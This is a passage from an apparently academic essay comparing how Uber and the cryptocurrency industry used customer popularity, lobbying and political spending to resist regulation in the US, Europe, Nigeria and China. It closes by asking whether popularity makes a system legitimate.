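Uber is a better test of these ideas than TikTok, because it launched much the same service in hundreds of cities within a few years and governments reacted very differently. Most disputes concerned its cheapest service, in which people without a commercial licence drive passengers in their own cars. Uber calls this service UberX in the United States and called it UberPop in Europe, where UberX means a ride with a licensed driver.

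*Uber Über Regulation?* finds that regulators approved Uber and similar companies in 31 of the 40 largest US cities. Regulators rarely enforced the old rules harshly, even where the companies were operating illegally. Organised taxi interests made approval only somewhat less likely. Like Barry and Pollman, the study credits the companies with mobilising their customers to campaign for them.

The count covers one industry in one country and doesn't prove that riders caused the approvals. A regulator who thought the local taxis were dreadful might have approved Uber without receiving a single email. We can learn more from the places where Uber was popular and still lost.

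### New York in 2015 and 2018

In June 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the city council proposed a temporary limit on new app-based cars while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber responded with television advertisements and a special view in its app that showed riders the empty map it said the cap would bring. *Disrupting Democracy* (Claypool, 2016), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen that is openly hostile to Uber, describes the company's other tactics. Uber hired political operatives with ties to the mayor and to the state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, and attacked the plan at a press conference with African-American leaders in Harlem. Its lobbyists drafted an executive order for Cuomo that would have exempted the company from the city's licensing rules. Cuomo publicly took Uber's side, and de Blasio dropped the cap in return for a four-month study and some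 data.

De Blasio had weaknesses unrelated to Uber's riders, and he might have struggled to defend the cap even against a much less popular company. Taxi industry donors had given more than $550,000 to his 2013 campaign, and a majority of New Yorkers came to believe that the cap was mainly a favour to those donors. The traffic study, released in January 2016, attributed congestion to freight, construction and population growth.

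Three years later the council passed a similar cap by 39 votes to 6, according to Fleishman (2018), in *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*. The city stopped issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for 12 months and set minimum pay for drivers. Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) described the cap as the first in any major American city. By July 2017 Uber was already providing 289,000 trips a day in the city, more than the yellow taxis, according to Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*. If the number of users decided these contests, Uber should have won the second more easily than the first.

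One change was that riders had less to lose from a cap by 2018. Courthouse News, citing official data, reported that the city had about 12,600 app-based vehicles in 2015 and more than 80,000 in 2018. A freeze in 2015 would have stopped the fleet's growth while it was still rapid, but by 2018 riders could keep a fleet more than six times as large.

The drivers' interests had changed even more. Each new car competed with those already on the road, and incomes had fallen, so drivers who already had a licence stood to gain from a freeze on new ones. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance's *Historic Victory for Drivers as Mayor Signs into Law Uber Cap* (2018) credits the result to an alliance between yellow cab and Uber drivers, which held more than 25 actions from November 2017 onward. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber had recognised, collected 16,000 signatures for minimum pay, according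 to Smart Cities Dive. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* records that supporters of the cap cited the suicides of several drivers as evidence of what the city had allowed to happen to the trade.

This gave the city a much better argument. In 2015 it had talked mostly about traffic, and Uber could say that the cap would hurt riders and people who wanted to drive. In 2018, Valdez points out, the city argued that the lack of rules was hurting the people who depended on Uber. The company's reputation had also suffered; WRAL mentions very public complaints of discrimination and describes many of Uber's problems as self-inflicted. "This time the drivers won," de Blasio told a rally after the vote.

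One city isn't enough to tell which of these changes mattered most, but the outcome is hardest to explain without the drivers changing sides. A company can dismiss criticism from taxi owners as protectionism, but it can't easily say the same of its own drivers.

### Austin and the Texas legislature

In Austin, Texas, Uber lost a popular vote. Uber and Lyft, its main American rival, had started operating there in 2014, although city officials said the rules didn't permit them. The council gave them temporary permission, then voted 9 to 2 in December 2015 to require fingerprint checks of their drivers, which taxi drivers already had to undergo. The companies funded a political committee that paid people to collect the roughly 25,000 signatures needed to force a referendum.

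Claypool reports that the committee received $8.6 million from the two companies. The previous record for a campaign in Austin was $1.2 million, in a race for mayor. The committee outspent one opposing group by 50 to 1, and Uber sent its customers text messages asking for their votes "to keep Uber in Austin". In May 2016 voters kept the fingerprint rule by 56 percent to 44. Both companies left the city the following Monday.

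The vote was on fingerprint checks, a milder correction than withdrawal, but the companies turned it into a vote on withdrawal by threatening to leave. Many people presumably wanted both Uber and fingerprint checks, and may have thought the companies were bluffing. Losing them was also less painful than it might have been, because other apps, including a local non-profit called RideAustin, accepted the fingerprint rule and took over much of the business.

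The voters' decision lasted about a year. In 2015, Uber had lobbied the Texas legislature for a law that would override city rules, spending between $420,000 and $945,000, but the bill failed. The day after the referendum, a state senator promised to try again. In May 2017, the legislature passed a law that put ride-hailing under a state agency, stopped cities from adding their own requirements and did not require fingerprinting. Uber and Lyft promptly returned to Austin.

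Most members of that legislature did not answer to Austin's voters. They may have been following their own constituents' wishes, since an online petition for the 2015 bill had more than 100,000 signatures. But the people who had voted directly on the fingerprint rule had chosen to keep it, after hearing far more from the companies than from anyone else.

### London's two refusals

Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in September 2017, objecting to how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers, among other things. An online petition gathered 500,000 signatures within hours, according to *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018). The prime minister, Theresa May, called the decision disproportionate. Transport for London didn't back down, but the law allowed Uber to keep operating while it appealed, so riders never lost the service.

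By the time a magistrate heard the appeal in June 2018, Uber had new managers and policies and accepted that the original refusal had been justified. The magistrate had to decide whether the company had since become "fit and proper" to hold a licence. She gave it one for 15 months, with conditions that included regular independent audits. In November 2019 the authority refused again, after finding that unauthorised drivers could upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its checks, appealed again and won an 18-month licence in September 2020.

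The petition probably had little to do with the outcome. It didn't prevent the second refusal, and the magistrates were judging the company's conduct, not its popularity. Culpepper and Thelen expect courts to be independent in this way, but in London the courts let Uber keep operating, so a body that can ignore public opinion isn't necessarily stricter than one that can't.

### California's Proposition 22

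California's dispute was about employment. In 2019 its legislature made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack the minimum wage, overtime pay and other employee protections. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. They threatened to stop operating in the state, and an appeals court suspended the order.

Meanwhile, the companies had taken the question to the voters. Proposition 22 would keep app-based drivers as contractors but give them some benefits, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it, but not for time spent waiting for one. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, about ten times as much as their opponents and a state record at the time. In November 2020 the measure passed with about 59 percent of the vote.

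Proposition 22 also made later correction harder. Before the vote, the state had the will and the legal ability to change the drivers' status. The vote removed most of that ability, because the legislature now needs a seven-eighths majority to amend the measure.

In both Texas and California, the companies lost first and won later. Austin's voters rejected what they wanted, but the Texas legislature then granted it. In California the legislature refused them first, and the voters later sided with them. The companies heavily outspent their opponents in both referendums, so money alone can't explain why they lost in Austin and won in California. But they needed only one win in each state, and after one body refused them they could turn to another.

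In *How to Manage the Wolf in the Fold*, Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026) compare California with the Canadian province of British Columbia. They want scholars to study governments more closely, particularly how officials explain themselves to the public and which institutional constraints keep them from making a clear case. New York fits this well, since the city won once it could say whom it was protecting. In 2024, British Columbia set the same 120 percent pay floor for app-based drivers as California, but it classed them as employees under its employment standards law. A government could therefore adopt California's compromise on pay without adopting its position on legal status.

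### Germany, Sweden and the issue that starts the fight

Thelen argues that Uber caused a different problem in each country, and that the central issue in each dispute determined who joined in. She compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, using interviews, official documents and 631 newspaper articles about disputes over Uber up to June 2016.

In the United States, the argument was mostly about competition and consumer choice and was fought city by city. Uber could present the local taxi companies as a monopoly and play cities off against each other. Unions cared about the drivers' employment status, but that question went mainly to the courts, where it dragged on while Uber gained more customers.

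Germany's taxi market was much like America's, with limits on the number of cabs, but its taxi companies had national associations that acted at once. Uber offered UberPop in Berlin from April 2014. By September a court in Frankfurt had issued a nationwide injunction, and a fuller ruling followed in March 2015. The early lawsuits kept drivers away, so customers waited a long time for rides even in Munich, and few grew attached to the service. The dispute also stayed in court, where taxi companies could emphasize obeying the law and a petition was of little use to Uber. The taxi industry appears in 58 percent of the German articles studied, compared with 23 percent of the American ones.

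Sweden had deregulated its taxis in 1990, so Uber fitted in easily at first and built a following. But the Swedish tax agency couldn't see the payments to drivers, because fares went to Uber's European headquarters in the Netherlands, which passed on the drivers' share. General taxation funds most Swedish social benefits, so this worried unions as well as taxi companies. Together with the tax authorities, they appealed to Swedes as taxpayers. Tax authorities appear in 28 percent of the Swedish articles. Uber dropped UberPop in May 2016 but kept its service with licensed drivers, and a government commission proposed a way for apps to report fares to the tax agency.

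Thelen's explanation accounts for the Swedish unions' priorities, which the strength of unions or taxi companies can't explain. Swedish unions are far stronger than American ones, but they fought mainly over tax and much less over employment status, because a Swedish driver gets health care and most other benefits regardless of status. Her explanation is less convincing for Germany. She says herself that competition was the first issue in all three countries, so the German result may owe more to the speed of the lawsuits than to what they were about. Newspaper articles also record which issues were prominent, and an issue may become prominent because a powerful group is already pushing it.

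Germany and Sweden suggest two ways to keep popular benefits from weakening the will to correct a system. German courts acted before many people depended on UberPop. Swedish politicians acted after Uber had become popular, but they corrected the tax problem and let people keep their rides.

### Who held the power?

Valdez also thinks that early rules matter, but for another reason. She argues that Uber gets "infrastructural power" from connecting many groups that need each other. Riders depend on it for transport and drivers for income, and some public agencies use its data or pay for its rides. The more of these groups it connects, the more people a new rule will disturb. Strict rules at the start keep the company small and therefore weak. Uber usually responds with what she calls "contentious compliance", obeying just enough of the law to stay in business while fighting the rest.

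The outcomes in her three cities match her prediction. New York had no limit on for-hire cars when Uber arrived, and Uber grew very large there while facing only light regulation. Madrid allowed roughly one private-hire licence for every 30 taxis. Uber won less than a tenth of the market, and in 2018 the Spanish government wrote the limit into law. Berlin required hire cars to return to their base after each trip, which removed much of the advantage of an app, and Uber got almost no change in the rules.

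Valdez criticises the platform-power account for covering only places where companies had already flourished and for considering only consumers. Both objections are fair, and New York's drivers show why the second matters. But her own theory has trouble explaining why Uber lost in New York in 2018, when it had far more infrastructural power than in 2015. She replies that the city turned this power against the company, since so many people now depended on Uber that their welfare became a reason to regulate it. That is plausible, but it means that the same growth can explain a victory or a defeat, and the theory doesn't predict which. Proposition 22 is also an awkward example for her, because she lists it among the regulations that companies put up with, though they wrote it and paid for it.

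*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) gives a less flattering picture of the users' role. It examines Uber in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and describes an elite-driven pattern it calls "challenger capture". In the older idea of regulatory capture, an established industry gets regulators to serve its interests, whereas here the newcomer does. Uber first gets away with ignoring the existing rules, and then politicians write separate rules for it, largely on terms it accepts, while the taxi rules stay in place.

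On this view, riders and drivers have no independent power. They are too scattered to organise, so they rely on what Collier, Dubal and Carter call surrogates, organised groups that speak for them but have interests of their own. Uber is one of these surrogates. It can mobilise thousands of riders and drivers, but it chooses the cause and writes the message. The participants may be sincere, since most drivers do want Uber to stay in business, but the campaign gives them no way to ask for higher pay as well.

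*Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), a working paper, reports that most of the protests drivers organised by themselves drew fewer than 30 people. When Uber cut fares by as much as 20 percent in 2016, drivers in San Francisco demonstrated, but the cuts stayed. Some drivers called for a boycott during that year's Super Bowl. Although the app made it easy for drivers to support Uber's campaigns, it made a boycott very hard to sustain. If enough drivers log off, the shortage pushes fares up, and the higher fares tempt other drivers to log on.

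The paper also finds that legislators mostly ignored the drivers' concerns. By August 2016, 34 states had passed ride-hailing laws, which covered matters such as safety and insurance but rarely drivers' rights. Uber got at least six states to declare that its drivers were contractors. In Alaska, officials fined Uber $71,000 for misclassifying its drivers, and the company left. Two years later the legislature exempted the company from the workers' compensation rules, and Uber came back.

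### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Platform power and challenger capture both predict that Uber will usually win, so we can't determine which is right by counting its victories. Thelen, citing Collier, Dubal and Carter, reports that most state bills on Uber had more than 70 percent support in both parties. This is also consistent with both explanations, since legislators might have been afraid of their voters or might have been listening to the same lobbyists.

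The two explanations make different predictions about rules that matter a great deal to Uber and very little to its riders. If politicians fear angry riders, Uber should do well in disputes over prices and waiting times, and worse in disputes over who pays when a driver is injured. If Uber has captured the process, it should do well in both. The laws on contractor status and the Alaskan exemption therefore count in favour of capture. They aren't conclusive, because Alaskans had lost the service and may have wanted it back, and because employing drivers would probably raise fares. Better evidence would come from states where Uber never threatened to leave and the rule barely affected fares.

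Researchers could also compare the dates of the 34 state laws with the number of riders and the amount of lobbying in each state. If states with few riders legislated as early as states with many, fear of angering riders can't be the main reason for the laws. Officials' private records could show whether they discussed voters' reactions before or after they met Uber. The draft order for Governor Cuomo shows that Uber had remarkable access to him, but not why he was willing to listen. He may have liked the company's cause because it was popular.

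Lobbying and public support can be hard to separate, as they were in Illinois. In 2014 the state's House passed a bill to regulate ride-hailing by 80 votes to 26, and Uber wanted the governor, Pat Quinn, to veto it. Claypool describes 13 lobbyists and lobbying firms, including Quinn's former chief of staff, and a promise by Uber to create 425 jobs, but only some of them if Quinn signed the bill. Quinn vetoed it. Uber then mailed 60,000 fliers to voters in the districts of undecided legislators, and the leader of the effort to override the veto gave up after a private meeting with Uber's lobbyists. The lobbyists seem to have been mainly responsible for the bill's defeat, but the fliers would have been pointless if legislators didn't care what riders thought.

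On the evidence so far, challenger capture explains more of the American record. It accounts for Texas, where the legislature overruled the only voters who had been asked, and for the neglect of drivers almost everywhere. But it depends on Uber's popularity with users, since an unpopular company with the same lobbyists would have had much less to threaten politicians with. It also doesn't easily explain why California's legislature regulated Uber against the company's will. New York's cap fits better, even though Uber spent almost $1 million on lobbying in 2018 and lost, because Collier, Dubal and Carter expect scattered groups to change allies, and the drivers had found new surrogates in the taxi workers' alliance and the unions.

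### What the corrections achieved

Some authorities withdrew a service, others attached conditions to a licence, and others wrote separate rules for ride-hailing. The table gives the current legal position in each place.

| Place | What the authorities wanted | The law now |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | A cap on new cars and minimum pay | Both continue, with exemptions from the cap such as wheelchair-accessible cars |
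| Austin | Fingerprint checks | Texas law overrides city rules and requires no fingerprints |
| London | No licence for Uber | Uber operates under a licence that it must renew periodically |
| California | Employee status for drivers | The state's Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in 2024; a law in force since January 2026 lets drivers unionise as contractors |
| Germany | No unlicensed drivers | UberPop remains illegal; Uber works with licensed taxi and hire-car firms, and hire cars must still generally return to base |
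| Sweden | Licensed drivers and taxable fares | Drivers need a taxi licence; app-based taxis can use approved equipment in place of a taximeter |
| Madrid | Few private-hire cars | Uber uses licensed hire cars; in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled against a one-in-thirty limit in Barcelona |

Withdrawal succeeded in removing UberPop from Germany and Spain, but Uber came back to both countries. A Madrid court shut down UberPop in December 2014, and by March 2016 Uber had returned with licensed drivers. Its head for southern Europe admitted that copying the American model had been a mistake, but kept asking for the law to change. Valdez reports that Uber's hire cars in Berlin did not always return to base as the law required. Banning one version of the service got passengers licensed drivers, but the authorities still had to enforce the other rules.

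London's refusals to license Uber achieved more than a ban would have. Uber changed its management and its checks on drivers because it risked losing one of its largest markets. The short licences also gave the authority a fixed date to review the company, and it discovered the problem with the photographs before one of these reviews. Under a long licence, the authority would have had to find the will to confront Uber about the problem without a scheduled review.

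How well this kind of pressure works depends on how much the company needs the place. Uber threatened to leave both Houston and Austin over rules it disliked, but it left only Austin, which has about half as many people. Valdez cites this observation by Collier, Dubal and Carter, who add that in its largest markets Uber has ended up accepting even the rules it most opposed. A small city that copied London might lose the service.

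Before New York's minimum pay rule took effect, economists estimated that it would raise drivers' pay by 22.5 percent on average. Uber hurried to register more drivers before the licence cap began. Later it limited how many drivers could be logged on at once, which reduced the cost of the pay rule to the company but left some drivers unable to work when they wanted to. The cap also protected existing licence holders from new competitors. Those drivers will have something to lose if the city ever lifts it, much as taxi medallion owners once did.

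Courts in Germany and Spain stopped UberPop within a year of its launch. Uber had more time to grow in London, New York and Sweden, and the lasting corrections there kept the service much the same for riders. We would expect this if dependence makes withdrawal harder, but there are only a few cases, and the places that acted quickly differed in other ways. Germany's taxi associations were well organised before Uber arrived, and might have beaten it a few years later too.

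## Cryptocurrency: a constituency of owners and donors

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that a network of computers records on a shared ledger called a blockchain. People can spend them or send them abroad, but most Americans who have them bought them as an investment. Riders who defend Uber want to keep their cheap rides, while cryptocurrency owners may have a lot to lose even if they never use their tokens for anything. Owners also have a reason to start defending cryptocurrency much earlier than riders do with Uber.

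### Why owners resist early

Suppose a token will be worth $100 if American exchanges can keep trading it and $40 if a court rules that they can't. While investors put the chance of such a ruling at 10 percent, the token should sell for about $94. Then a regulator announces a lawsuit, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the price drops to $70. Holders have lost $24 per token, although the court may take years to rule and may rule against the regulator. They can't avoid the loss by selling, since buyers now offer only $70. A migrant who uses the same network to send $200 home each month loses nothing unless the service closes.

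In June 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American investment markets, sued Coinbase, the country's largest crypto exchange. Coinbase's shares fell about 12 percent that day. Three days later, before a judge had ruled on any part of the case, the trading app Robinhood said it would drop Solana, Cardano and Polygon, three cryptocurrencies the SEC had named in the lawsuit.

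Stakes also vary much more among owners than among users, since a company can easily hold a million tokens but nobody takes a million Uber rides. In the example, that company would lose $24 million on the announcement, while someone with ten tokens would lose $240. A large owner can therefore find it worthwhile to pay for lobbyists on its own, which avoids Olson's problem of organising a big group. Crypto also fits the transitional gains trap, since latecomers bought at prices that already reflected the hope of lenient treatment.

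Many people are both owners and users. One way to separate the two motives is to imagine the government offering to buy every token at yesterday's price and then shutting the network down. Someone who cared only about the tokens' value would accept the offer, but someone who cared only about using the network would still object.

Owners don't resist every correction. A rule that makes buyers trust a token can raise its price, and owners are the first victims of fraud. When the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its customers lost access to billions of dollars they had deposited. We should expect owners to fight rules that threaten trading and welcome those that reassure new buyers.

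### From a warning to lawsuits

American law requires companies to register before they sell securities, such as shares, to the public. Exchanges that trade securities must register too. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, securities include any investment of money in a common enterprise whose profits come from other people's efforts. The SEC (2017) applied this test to The DAO, an investment fund run through software, and concluded that its tokens were securities. It brought no charges, but warned that sellers of similar tokens, and exchanges that traded them, had to register unless they qualified for an exemption.

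Coinbase opened in 2012 with only bitcoin. It offered about 55 tokens by April 2021 and about 254 by March 2023, but never registered as a securities exchange. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023, one day after suing Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange (Schwartz, 2023, *‘You simply can’t ignore the rules because you don’t like them’*). The SEC (2023) accused Coinbase of combining the work of an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency, which other securities markets keep separate, and of depriving investors of inspections and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

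Coinbase replied that it was not trading securities, so the SEC had no authority over it. In March 2024 the judge let most of the case go ahead, writing that the transactions "fall comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years (Failla, 2024, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*). But the ruling found only that the SEC's accusations were plausible, and the case never reached a verdict. Another judge in the same court had reached a mixed result in 2023 in the SEC's case against the crypto company Ripple, holding that Ripple had broken the law when it sold its token, XRP, to institutions, but not when it sold to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Coinbase was thus in a legal gray area, much as Marc Andreessen's lawyer had predicted for bitcoin.

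### Rules that may have been impossible to follow

The industry's best defence is that it asked for rules it could obey and the SEC refused to write them. Coinbase petitioned for new rules in July 2022, almost a year before the lawsuit. Ambro (2025) lists its complaints in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. A decentralised network may have nobody in charge who could register a token or make the required disclosures. Brokers must keep "physical possession" or control of customers' securities, but SEC staff generally did not accept holding a token's private key, the password needed to transfer it, as sufficient. Coinbase also calculated that the capital rules might require its parent company to put in a dollar of its own cash for every dollar of tokens that customers left with it. If these complaints are right, Coinbase could not have become legal just by filing paperwork,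 and an order to register was close to a ban.

The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, strengthened this defence. In May 2021 he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework and that only Congress could really fix this, but that August he said there was "actually a lot of clarity". The SEC had also allowed Coinbase to sell shares to the public that spring, when the company's main business was already publicly known.

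In December 2023 the SEC rejected the petition in one paragraph. The appeals court found this explanation so thin that it was "arbitrary and capricious" and told the agency to give a better one, but declined to order it to write rules. One of the judges, Stephanos Bibas, went further, writing that sporadic enforcement of ill-fitting rules "targets a whole industry and risks de facto banning it", according to Blockworks' *‘Arbitrary and capricious’ strikes again*.

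The law may well have covered many of these tokens while the SEC failed to explain how an exchange could comply. That failure is a good argument for new rules, and perhaps for suspending the lawsuits until the rules were ready. It is a weaker excuse for the companies that sold new tokens after the 2017 warning. Coinbase added about 200 tokens in the two years when, by its own account, nobody could say which were securities.

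### The 2024 election and the dropped cases

By the time the appeals court ruled, the industry had found a faster way to change the policy. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen's venture capital firm were the main donors to Fairshake, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Fairshake and two sister committees spent more than $130 million in the 2024 elections. About $10 million of that was spent opposing Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, who lost in the March primary. Two months later, 71 House Democrats voted with Republicans for a crypto bill that the SEC's chair opposed.

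The largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto critic who chaired the Senate banking committee. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to defeat him. When he lost, it announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Donald Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but in July 2024 he promised a cheering bitcoin conference that he would fire Gensler. He may have wanted the audience's votes or the industry's donations. His family also launched its own crypto business, World Liberty Financial, that September, so he had a personal financial interest in crypto when he chose the SEC's leaders soon afterward.

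Five weeks after Trump took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. The SEC (2025) said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not rest "on any assessment of the merits". A new task force was going to develop the clear rules the industry wanted, but the agency dropped the lawsuit before it had any. It also paused its case against Binance that month and dropped it in May. Coinbase paid no fine and changed nothing in its business, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), and the terms of its dismissal prevent the SEC from filing the same claims again. The agency had lost the will to correct Coinbase, and it also gave up part of its legal ability to do so, which a future chair who disagrees can't recover.

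### One law passed and one stuck

Congress enacted part of the industry's programme. The Senate passed the GENIUS Act by 68 votes to 30, and Trump signed it in July 2025. The Act covers stablecoins, tokens that companies promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and publish details of these reserves each month. In return, stablecoins from approved issuers do not count as securities. The Act takes full effect by January 2027.

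The act corrects a real danger as well as making a concession, since an issuer that ran out of reserves could ruin its customers. The companies still wanted it, unsurprisingly, because the rule reassures buyers. Stablecoin holders can't hope for a rising price, so they are probably the crypto holders most like Uber's riders.

The industry cared more about the Clarity Act, which would settle who regulates the rest of the market. The bill would split oversight between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of it. Critics saw this as a way to avoid strict supervision, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), and the industry denied it. The House passed a version in 2025. In the Senate, a motion to take up the bill needed 60 votes. On 15 September 2026 it got 49, with 50 against, according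 to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

In mid-November, supporters of the CLARITY Act were still trying to pass it. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). The current text expires on 3 January 2027, and one crypto executive expects no progress until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

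For now, the exchanges depend mostly on a regulator's decision not to sue them. That decision is less valuable to owners than a law would be, because the next president could appoint another regulator like Gensler. That risk lowers the price of their tokens today, which may be why the industry kept spending after its lawsuits ended.

### How many people were behind it?

A Coinbase executive told NPR before the Senate vote that "tens of millions of Americans" invest in crypto, which is roughly true. According to the Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), part of its yearly survey of household finances, 10 percent of adults, or about 27 million people, held or used cryptocurrency in 2025. The share had fallen from 12 percent in 2021 to 7 percent in 2023. The survey is online, so it may overstate the numbers slightly.

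Only 2 percent of American adults had used crypto to buy something or send money, so few would have lost a payment method they had used if every crypto network had stopped working that year. Among people without a bank account, who might need it most, the figure was 6 percent. Nine percent of adults had bought or held crypto as an investment.

The industry's counts are higher. Coinbase has often said that 52 million Americans own crypto, citing a 2023 survey it commissioned. That is almost twice the Federal Reserve's number, partly because Coinbase's figure counts anyone who owns crypto, while the Fed's counts people who used it in the past year. Coinbase had 108 million customers, according to the SEC's complaint, but this includes people abroad and dormant accounts, and only about eight million traded in a typical month. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase launched in 2023,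 has claimed more than two million supporters. Joining takes a few taps on a phone, so this figure has the same weakness as Uber's petitions.

Most other Americans don't trust cryptocurrency. In Pew Research Center figures published in October 2024, 63 percent had little or no confidence that cryptocurrencies were reliable and safe, and 5 percent were extremely or very confident. The figures appear in ICBA's *Pew research* (2024), a summary by a trade association of small banks, which compete with crypto firms but had no part in the survey. People have some grounds for distrust. The Federal Reserve found that 65 percent of crypto fraud victims lost money they never recovered, compared with 31 percent for debit cards.

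Voters may still have been behind the change in policy. Many people who distrust crypto may not consider it when they vote, while an owner with half her savings in bitcoin may vote on that issue alone. If even a tenth of 27 million owners did so, they could decide close races, and a politician would be sensible to please them and ignore the 63 percent.

The donors' behaviour suggests that they didn't expect owners to vote to protect their tokens. Fairshake's advertisements in 2024 rarely mentioned cryptocurrency and instead attacked or praised candidates over ordinary issues such as jobs, crime and honesty. Uber, by contrast, put its service at the centre of its campaigns because riders cared about it. If Fairshake had thought that Ohioans cared as much about cryptocurrency, it would presumably have told them that their tokens were in danger.

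Federal Election Commission filings through 11 November show $168.1 million in crypto spending on the 2026 elections, $113.8 million for candidates and $54.4 million against them, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026). Fairshake and its two sister committees spent about $155 million of this. A Fairshake spokesman claimed that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

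Brown ran again in Ohio and won, although crypto committees spent more than $40 million supporting his opponent and another $24 million opposing him, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The industry had spent much less when he lost in 2024. Both results followed the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026, so Fairshake may have taken credit in 2024 for a defeat that would have happened anyway.

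Fairshake's reputation could still have frightened legislators, and White thinks much of its influence came from this fear. But the Senate blocked the Clarity Act seven weeks before the 2026 election, when Fairshake still looked unbeatable and had plenty left to spend. The money probably made many politicians friendlier to crypto without giving the industry control of Congress. At the SEC, where policy changed most, the industry only had to help one side win the presidency, and Trump had his own reasons to change the policy.

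### Nigeria and China

In February 2021, Nigeria's central bank tried to cut crypto off from the banking system by telling banks to close the accounts of customers who traded it. Nigerians switched to trading with each other. A buyer sent naira, the national currency, directly to a seller's bank account, and an online platform held the tokens until the money arrived. This looked like any other transfer to the bank. In 2023 Chainalysis, a company that tracks crypto transactions, ranked Nigeria second in the world for adoption by ordinary people.

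Many of these people needed the service because the naira was losing value quickly and dollars were hard to get. They saved in dollar stablecoins or used crypto to receive money from abroad. In December 2023 the central bank relented and allowed banks to serve licensed crypto companies.

Two months later the government blocked access to Binance and detained two of its executives, blaming the exchange for the naira's fall. This suggests that popular demand had not broken the government's will, and that it would probably have enforced the ban if enforcement had been easy. But it could not stop millions of private transfers, and licensing at least let it see some of them. The central bank also had a new governor by then, and Nigeria was trying to get off an international money-laundering watch list, which required it to supervise the trade.

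China went further and has kept its bans. It banned token sales and closed its exchanges in 2017. In 2021 it banned bitcoin mining, the computing work that keeps the network running, and declared all crypto trading illegal. Enforcement has been incomplete. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China still had about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining in early 2022, and in November 2025 the central bank complained that speculation had returned and reaffirmed the ban.

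Chinese owners had the same reason to resist as American ones but few ways to act on it. They could not fund a political action committee like Fairshake, and no opposition candidate could promise to replace the central bank's governor. They also had less to lose than it might seem, because bitcoin trades worldwide, whereas a New York taxi medallion is worth nothing outside New York. Miners could ship their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas, and owners who kept their coins saw the price reach a record two months after the 2021 ban.

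### Crypto compared with ride-hailing

A crypto token can have owners before it has any users, so regulators don't get the early opening that German courts had with UberPop. Failla describes how developers typically sell new tokens to large investors first, often to fund the project, and only later promote them to the public. A regulator who steps in before the public arrives will already face investors who have money at stake and can afford lawyers. She may still do better than by waiting, since later buyers will include people with far less money to spare.

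Correcting the system without harming its defenders is also harder. New York's cap left riders with nearly all of their service, but a crypto owner's benefit is the price, which falls as soon as investors expect a serious restriction. Compensating owners would be expensive and would reward them for betting against enforcement. A rule like the reserve requirement for stablecoins is an exception, because it makes the product safer without threatening its value.

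The American case is a poor example of popular benefits weakening the will to correct. Few people used crypto for anything except investment, most of the public distrusted it, and a handful of companies did the organising. It looks more like "challenger capture", with the companies quoting the number of small owners to Congress. Nigeria's savers, whose naira were losing value, have much more in common with Go-Jek's passengers, and their government gave way mostly because it couldn't find them.

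## Whether popularity after the fact makes a system legitimate

When Indonesia's president let Go-Jek keep operating in 2015, his cabinet secretary said the reason was the number of people using it. Go-Jek's popularity explains why a politician would back down, but it doesn't settle whether the company had any right to operate.

Legality, popularity, benefit and legitimacy are easy to confuse. A system is legal if the law permits it, popular if many people want to keep it, beneficial if it leaves people better off overall, and legitimate if it operates rightfully. Systems often have some of these properties without the others. A majority can vote to keep a service that benefits them but does more harm than good. The protesters who sat down at segregated lunch counters in the American South broke the law and were widely unpopular, but few people now think they acted wrongly.

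Customers can't make an illegal service legal by liking it; a legislature, court or regulator has to act. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) notes that every American state allows people to form corporations only for lawful activities. *Corporate Disobedience* (Pollman, 2018) notes that directors who knowingly break the law lose the protection that courts usually give to business decisions. The harder question is whether a service's popularity gives legislatures, courts or regulators a good reason to make it legal.

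### Legitimacy from results and from participation

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a government's decisions even when they would prefer something else. He draws on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government "by the people" and "for the people" to distinguish two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they express what the people want, through their participation, and output legitimacy when their results serve the people's common interest and solve problems they could not solve alone.

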